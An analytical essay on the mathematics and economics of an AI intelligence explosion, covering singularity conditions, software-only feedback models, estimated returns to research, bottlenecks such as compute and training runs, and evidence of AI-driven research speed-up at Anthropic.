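*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula's population estimates stayed close to the real figures until the 1990s. By October 2026, the formula gave nearly two trillion people, while the real number was about 8.3 billion (TechSpot, *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month*, 2026).

The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gave an error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster expected some kind of control to keep the numbers down, not an infinite population. His paper discusses how a society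 might reduce the average family to a little over two children.

Families did get smaller, though mostly by choice. Shendruk notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared, and that the birth rate is now about half its 1960 level.

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population over a million years helps explain the formula's long success and its failure. In Ord's summary, Kremer found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea, such as a better plough, however many others are using it. For most of history, better technology produced more food, and more food allowed more children to survive. If the growth rate of population is proportional to population, then dN/dt = kN², so p is 2, as in von Foerster's formula.

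In this loop, people produce ideas, ideas produce wealth, and wealth used to produce more people, until richer families stopped having more children. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that AI could repair the broken link by turning money into researchers. On this view, copyability matters so much because a company that earns more from a better model can buy more chips and run more copies, which start work at once.

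The argument is plausible, but Kremer's data give it less support than they could, because the historical loop depended on people who were about equally good at everything and could feed themselves and build their own tools. Copies of a language model need chips made by a long chain of factories, so money buys researchers only as fast as those factories can expand, unless better software lets the same chips run more copies. A larger research staff also may not speed up progress proportionately, and economists' estimates of this effect for AI software differ widely.

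### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In August 2026 Ord asked whether dA/dt = kA^p makes singularities look more likely than they are. In that equation, anything that grows faster than an exponential eventually reaches infinity. To see whether this holds more generally, Ord replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that is always positive. A small rise in capability, dA, then takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up all these times gives the date of the singularity:

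t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the integral is finite, capability passes every level by that date; otherwise there is no singularity. The table shows how long each tenfold rise takes, in arbitrary units, for three functions.

| Rise in A | f(A) = A | f(A) = A(1 + log A) | f(A) = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.30 | 1.19 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 100 | 2.30 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.34 | 0.009 |
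| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.30 | 0.26 | 0.0009 |
| All later rises | Infinite | Infinite | 0.0001 |

With A², each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before, and the times add up to 1. With A, every tenfold rise takes equally long, which is exponential growth. In the middle column, which comes from Moravec's 2003 paper, the times keep shrinking, so growth is faster than any exponential, but they shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit. The solution is a double exponential, which stays finite at all times. After five units of time, A would be about 10⁶⁴, compared with 148 for ordinary exponential growth.

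Ord thinks a function of this kind could describe real research. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A because there are more colleagues to learn from, then progress would be proportional to A log A. Kurzweil also preferred this form, because he thought a finite world could hardly contain infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of functions gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, and a slight tendency for researchers to duplicate one another's work would slow growth to an exponential or less.

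### Growth in steps

Von Foerster's formula would have failed even if families had stayed large. Shendruk calculates that it required the population to be doubling every six months by the end of 2025, but a pregnancy takes nine months. The formula treats growth as perfectly smooth, as if every newborn immediately began to have children.

Equations for AI often treat improvement in the same way. But an AI system has to find an improvement, and then somebody has to build the better system before that system can look for the next one. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short to notice, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

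If A grows in steps that each take the same time, there is no singularity. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A², it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round instead adds A² to A, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. A grows extremely fast but stays finite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

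Ord therefore tracks the generation time, T, which is how long each round takes, separately from the gain in each round. His theorem states that capability has a mathematical singularity if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

If the rounds take infinite total time, only finitely many can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never exceeds it. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level before then.

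No gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. Suppose each round takes two years divided by its number, so that the first takes 2 years, the second 1, and the third two-thirds of a year. The total time then grows slowly but without limit. A thousand rounds take about 15 years and a million take about 29. If each round instead takes two years divided by the square of its number, the total is about 3.3 years, and even adding the same small amount in every round is enough to produce a singularity. Ord reports that Moravec found the same contrast when he asked how fast successive machines would have to become.

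The theorem also shows what Chalmers's argument would need to produce a mathematical singularity. His constant ratio meets the condition on gains, and so does a slower series in which intelligence rises by 10% divided by the generation number. If generation times started at two years and kept halving, even the slower series would reach infinity in four years.

That example also shows that a mathematical singularity can have little practical significance. The singularity exists only if rounds can become arbitrarily short. By the ninetieth generation, a round would have to be shorter than the time light takes to cross an atom, and intelligence would be only about 1.65 times its starting level.

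### Solomonoff's series with a three-month floor

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. New chips need factories and new models need training runs, and faster thinking doesn't make either instantaneous. Suppose each round in Solomonoff's series takes at least three months. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. The first three years and nine months are the same as in the original series. After that, speed doubles four times a year, so it grows 16-fold annually but never becomes infinite.

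| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – |
| One week | 256 times | About 10⁹⁶ times |
| Three months | 32 times | 540 million times |
| One year | 8 times | 512 times |

A minimum generation time of one year produces rapid but recognisable technical progress. Shortening it to one week gives a result of 10⁹⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so some physical limit on computers would have to end the growth much earlier. The minimum generation time therefore affects the outcome far more than whether the starting equation contains a singularity.

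The floor would also make each round feel longer to Hutter's researchers as they speed up. When they think 16 times as fast as at the start, a three-month round feels like four years. By the end of the fifth year they think 512 times as fast, and the same round feels like 128 years. They would spend most of that time waiting unless they found useful work that didn't depend on the next machine.

Ord's examples of real generation times range from decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months, for a better way of training a large model, and seconds, for a change to the program around such a model. A company could run the fastest loop millions of times, but that loop improves only a small part of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gained little from a better program when its model was the limiting factor. Ord suggests that governments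 might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. This seems sensible, since a company can time its training runs more easily than it can measure the intelligence of the resulting models.

Even with a minimum generation time, AI would improve very rapidly until it approached a limit on its capability. Ord lists several possible limits. The highest is that of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Energy and matter might set a lower limit, and the best possible silicon chip or neural network a lower one still. Training data might lack the information that some skills require. Or the first self-improving system might have a weakness that prevents its successors from getting near those limits. Forecasts of almost omniscient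 AI assume that only the highest limit matters.

A standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. When A is 1% of K, the second term slows growth by 1%, which would be hard to detect. When A is half of K, growth is half as fast as it would be without that term. A process can therefore look exponential for most of its history and still level off.

Ord combines the two kinds of limit into a sequence of phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, until capability levels off near the ceiling. In the series with a three-month floor, the acceleration lasts for three years and nine months. If the ceiling were a million times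 the starting speed, the computers would come close to it about four years later.

This seems a more realistic picture of an intelligence explosion than a curve that goes to infinity, but it is hardly reassuring. Ord points out that making research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Singularities that come from the measure

All of these models represent capability as a number, and Chalmers and Thorstad both had difficulty with this because the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Ord shows that a mathematical singularity depends less on the choice of scale than other kinds of growth do. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. So researchers who disagree about whether to use a logarithmic scale could disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential,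 but they would agree about whether it has a singularity.

The agreement fails if one of the scales has a maximum. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks, and this error rate falls by one percentage point a month. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs between failures, which here means the number of tasks between mistakes.

| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Average tasks per failure |
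|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column has a mathematical singularity in month 10, but the system only stops making mistakes on these tasks. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, because a different choice of measure removes it. Their classic example is the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations went to infinity, though physicists established decades later that nothing infinite happens there.

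Ord warns that the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress developed by the evaluator METR, has the same property. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of the longest tasks it can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks METR tests, however long they were. It might still learn more slowly than a person or lack originality, and a later model might do the same tasks with far less computation.

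Unlimited software efficiency would amount to unlimited computing power, but more computation might not help much with work that a computer can't check. Efficiency could therefore go to infinity in a model while some important abilities stayed below the human level.

Rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity is coming either. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Someone applying the standard equation to those first three months might nevertheless conclude that p was above 1 and calculate a date for infinity. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. Von Foerster had nearly two thousand years of data and had to extrapolate by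 less than 4% of that span.

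## The model in which better software alone feeds an explosion

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the outcome depends almost entirely on the growth exponent p, but the equation doesn't explain what sets p for AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson proposed a model to explain this in a 2025 report for Forethought, and Chan and colleagues analyzed a similar one in 2026. The model starts once AI does all the work of AI research, and it assumes that the AI company's stock of chips stays fixed. Any acceleration then has to come from better software, which lets the same chips do more research.

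### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the underlying idea as a fraction. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises is

optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort a given improvement takes. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. In an intelligence explosion, the system supplies more and more of the effort itself, so optimisation power grows. Progress speeds up only if recalcitrance grows more slowly than optimisation power. The fraction is useful for organising the question, but it doesn't specify how either quantity changes.

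Economists have measured something close to recalcitrance in other industries. Thorstad's figure for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that research productivity had fallen in fields from farming to semiconductors.

That finding does not settle whether a feedback loop would accelerate. Chipmakers' research effort rose about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If transistors had done the research, so that twice as many transistors meant twice as much effort, chip progress would have accelerated, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment,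 and the ratio would be lower if only the number of researchers had grown. Still, Thorstad's argument requires ideas to get harder to find fast enough to prevent acceleration, and the chip data don't show that.

### From the fraction to an equation

Let A be software efficiency and E the effective amount of research labour. The model sets the growth rate of A at

(dA/dt) ÷ A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The top of this fraction corresponds to optimisation power and the bottom to recalcitrance. The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers partly repeat one another's work. The depletion parameter, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team improves the software half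 as fast in percentage terms once it is twice as good.

While people do the research, E is roughly a headcount and depends little on A. Full automation makes E depend on A. If better software halves the computation that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. This requires copyability, since the company can use the freed chips only by loading more copies onto them. If the software instead makes training more efficient, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is also worth twice as many researchers, though they call this assumption potentially questionable.

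In both cases E is proportional to A. Writing kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant, k^λ. The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps getting better, but at an ever lower rate.

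### How Ho and Whitfill estimated r

Researchers can estimate r from history without knowing λ and β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must have grown equally fast. So λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

In a field where the number of researchers doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, r would be 2.

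Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 using historical data from three subfields of AI research. They measured research labour by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, all high enough for acceleration. But the 90% intervals are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes the possibility that progress would fade.

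The table shows what some of these values would mean if λ were 1 and the first doubling of efficiency took 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 3.1 times as long | Never |
| 0.73 | 1.3 times as long | Never |
| 1.07 | 96% as long | 7.7 years |
| 2.09 | 70% as long | 13 months |
| 3.21 | 62% as long | 11 months |

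Counting authors also introduces errors, because a narrow count misses outsiders whose ideas the field borrowed, while a broad one includes many people who contributed nothing. Either error distorts the estimate of r if the group wrongly omitted or included grew at a different rate from the rest.

A more serious problem for this model is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress the estimates credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, or from ideas that only work on them. Then r would be lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation the model describes.

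Other omissions tend to make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the main stage of training and leave out later gains, such as those from better tools for a finished model. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, though an exceptional researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. I think the estimates show that an r above 1 is quite plausible, but they are too rough to support much more.

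### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the first they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress now takes to double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, they get

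4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, since people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. We can't use steady past growth to correct the figure, because it determines only the ratio of λ to β, and many pairs of values share that ratio.

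If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is about 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the one before, and research reaches a tenfold pace after about 12 doublings, or about 23 months. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, it takes 44 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

A lower λ also makes the forecast more sensitive to limits on how far software can improve. With Chan and colleagues' values, software has to become about 370 times as efficient for progress to reach ten times its original pace. With λ at 1 the figure is about 3,900 times, and with λ at 0.5 it is about 15 million. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there is. If software could improve only 100-fold before r fell below 1, progress would peak at about 6 times today's pace with Chan and colleagues' values and 3.6 times with λ at 1.

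Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore extends the model to include the distance to the limits of software, diminishing returns to parallel labour, and an initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues' calculation omits this speed-up and starts at today's pace, although they estimate that a single company could be running the equivalent of millions of researchers by the time AI takes over. A large initial speed-up would shorten all of the times above.

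The equation goes to infinity after about 19 months with the first set of values and 26 months with λ at 1. Chan and colleagues don't expect this to happen in reality. They point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, that hardware speed is limited, and that economists have tested such equations mostly on industries growing by a few per cent a year.

### Whether chips would limit the experiments

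The basic model assumes that more research labour is enough. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. They looked at how much AI companies used of each as the relative price of researchers and chips changed, and fitted two versions of an economic model to the data. In the version that counts experiment compute directly, researchers can substitute for chips quite easily, and a software explosion remains possible. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that version, researchers and chips have to increase together, so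 a fixed stock of chips prevents an explosion.

More efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments a company can run. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten of these a year, and then learns to train equally good models with half the compute. It could now repeat its old experiments with half the compute. But it wants to know what works for the better model that it can now train, and that model uses as much compute as the old one did. The company can still run only ten full-size experiments a year, however many such improvements it makes, while its AI workforce might grow a hundredfold.

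The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments need to be full-size. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and an automated workforce might learn to do this better or find methods that need fewer experiments. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the researchers might find this out only by paying to train the large one.

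Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and suggest how companies could get better evidence. A company could give different teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. The experiment would cost less if the company varied AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they said that twice the researchers would barely help, that would be some evidence for the second version, though managers could easily misjudge a situation unfamiliar to them.

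### Gains that depend on larger computers

A fixed stock of chips could also limit what better software achieves. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that training methods have improved much more for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the Gundlach team's figures as about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. One reason is that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is far more efficient than older designs with a great deal of training compute, but only slightly more efficient with little.

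These figures greatly change Chan and colleagues' calculation. If software improves 2.5-fold a year, the first doubling takes about 9 months instead of 4.5, and progress reaches a tenfold pace after almost three years. At 1.5-fold a year, the first doubling takes about 20 months, and reaching the tenfold pace takes six and a half years. Both rates could be wrong for a company with a very large but fixed number of chips, because no leading company has been in that position.

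Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing. The researchers would have discovered an excellent method for a computer that they didn't own. If the company later bought ten times as much compute, capability would jump to a million. Under these assumptions, automated research could produce a brief surge, followed by a long wait for new chips.

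But companies may have found methods that suit larger computers because they kept buying larger computers. If their supply of computers stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of a given machine, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this response directed technical change. It makes an explosion on fixed chips more plausible, but it also makes past rates of progress a poor guide to how fast the new methods would come.

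### Data, training runs and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text for training will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that is better than they are. Developers have partly worked around this by rewarding models for correct solutions. That method suits AI research better than biology, where many answers come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

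A software explosion might therefore begin in some fields and not reach others. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help with improving AI from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at mathematics, programming and making training efficient while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. This is a more specific form of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. They also point out that this unevenness might not last, because a narrow system might discover how to make models learn from much less experience, which would help in almost every field.

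Long training runs are a different kind of obstacle. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. The equation assumes that every gain reaches the researchers immediately. If gains reached them only every three months, when a training run ended, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 27 months instead of 17, with the same values of λ and β. The delay is moderate, but a fixed cycle also removes the mathematical singularity, for the reasons given in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

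The model also starts after full automation, so it leaves out the period when people still do some of the research. During that period, the share of the work people do limits the speed-up, though the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. In July 2026 Tom Davidson and three colleagues showed that automation can in principle overcome bottlenecks like this if it spreads fast enough. Their result applies to an economy that automates both software and hardware research, so it gives only indirect support to an explosion on fixed chips. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow research.

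The obstacles in this section could reinforce one another. A company might run short of full-size experiments just as its methods stop suiting its computers. But there is little direct evidence about any of these obstacles, and METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) concludes that the case for each bottleneck is not overwhelming. A long, rapid acceleration therefore remains possible.

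### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15% more research productivity per capability point, compared with about 9% now, and they don't assume full automation. The calculation is simple enough to check, and its weak points are easy to see.

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. In past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same amount. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, which makes r about 1. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep progress at the same pace. So research effort has to double with every 4.5 points, or grow roughly 15% per point.

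They calculate the actual figure by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so productivity doubled every 8 points, or grew about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

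Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. On those figures, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger than it is. Engineers' productivity is also only part of a company's research effort, which includes experiments.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, one doubling every 8.6 points would be enough, and the fourfold figure would just meet it. The comparison is loose, because Ho and Whitfill counted only labour as research effort. Some estimates put the growth of software efficiency at 10-fold a year instead of threefold, which would raise r to about 2. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute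 devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth did not speed up to match, r would be below 1 and the threshold would be higher.

I think this makes the comparison of 9% with 15% much less decisive than it looks. But it does show that a company could usefully track how much each new model speeds up its research, as well as what share of the work AI does. Cunningham and colleagues stress that even full automation isn't enough for acceleration to sustain itself. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. If that happens, the conditions of Eth and Davidson's model will roughly apply, but whether progress then accelerates will still depend on r.

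### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam, who writes about technology and is usually optimistic about it, expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, but not to explode. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That gap is much larger than Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, but it overlaps with the range in the METR survey.

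Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's argument that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace will take exponentially more chips and money. When he wrote, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Smith also cites a related analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has in fact accelerated, but that each unit of it has required more research spending.

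An experiment by METR gives Naam's point about diminishing returns some direct support. Tom Cunningham and colleagues had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares them to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach but can't reach any higher by searching longer. If all AI research is like this, millions of copies of today's models would soon run out of useful things to do. A better model might make more progress, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

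Rising costs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model already accounts for them through β, and better software in the model provides additional researchers on the same chips. Naam's point is much stronger if the growing expense is mainly for chips, because better software can't provide more of those. This part of the dispute therefore depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is right.

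The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics. In a passage that Smith quotes, he recalls that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that one has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, and that a computer can check many of the results in both. This is a fair answer to the observation that AI now automates only short pieces of research, since models were recently poor at mathematics too. But a proof needs no experiments, so the comparison doesn't address whether a shortage of chips for experiments would slow AI research. Patel also grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack some basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs.

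Later evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to speed up progress there. Even without that evidence, a lack of visible acceleration would be only weak evidence against the feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the loop to an epidemic, which grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Similarly, an improvement in AI starts a growing chain of improvements if it raises research productivity by more than rising difficulty lowers it. Burtsev calls the ratio of these effects a reproduction number. When it is just above 1, growth is at first too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. A company can also progress very quickly with a number below 1 if it keeps buying chips and hiring people.

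The time between one model and its successor also limits the speed. However much research a company does, a small advantage can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage can grow by at most 20% per cycle.

Burtsev's model also covers several companies that learn from one another. Suppose there are two, and each improvement at either one leads to further gains there worth 70% of the original. If the companies worked in isolation, these gains would die away. But if each improvement also leads to gains worth 40% at the other company, the total is 110%, and the gains across the two companies grow. A company that studied only its own research would conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, even though the industry as a whole had already crossed the threshold.

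## How fast AI has sped up research at Anthropic

Only the AI companies can directly measure the quantities that determine whether AI contributes enough to AI research to make that research accelerate. Anthropic has published some of them, and in the autumn of 2026 it let the evaluator METR inspect many more. Outsiders have not examined any other company's acceleration as closely.

### What Anthropic counts

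By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or approved and added to its software. This figure doesn't measure how much the code was worth or how long people spent specifying and reviewing it, so a company could pass 80% without working any faster.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research work AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share is a better sign of AI's independence than the amount of code it writes, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead, or smaller, if the tasks AI took over had never taken people long.

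The technology site Tom's Hardware reports two results from Anthropic's internal tests. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the second test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a big improvement in skill, but speeding up the test code 52 times doesn't speed up a whole training run by as much. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of one calculation cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited Anthropic's own test results.

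### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the true gain, in an analysis with which some colleagues disagree. Kwa (2026) starts from the formula

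U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in everything a researcher produces. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This version assumes researchers still spend half their time coding. They might not, so Kwa also varied how easily extra code can substitute for thinking, writing and discussion.

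| How well code replaces other work | Code written per hour of coding | Time spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 times as much |
| Moderately | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 times as much |
| Very well | 4.2 times as much | 95% | 3.07 times as much |

The answer hardly changes with how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers soon have enough of it and turn to other work. They could then have written eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would also have freed a lot of their time. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend nearly all day coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

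The calculation is more sensitive to what the code is worth. In a METR trial from early 2025, programmers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise is really 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate then falls to about 2, assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also be building things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on about 2.5, counting only AI's help with code.

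Research needs chips as well as labour, so when researchers get 2.5 times as much done, the company's models improve less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with the 0.55 power of labour and the 0.45 power of compute. Under that rule, making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds up research by 1.77 times, and researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress.

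Researchers' own estimates of the speedup are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. In the early-2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and concluded that the results were weak evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

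### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR therefore looked at how fast the models themselves were improving, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's team at the company was equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work.

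The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of new models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

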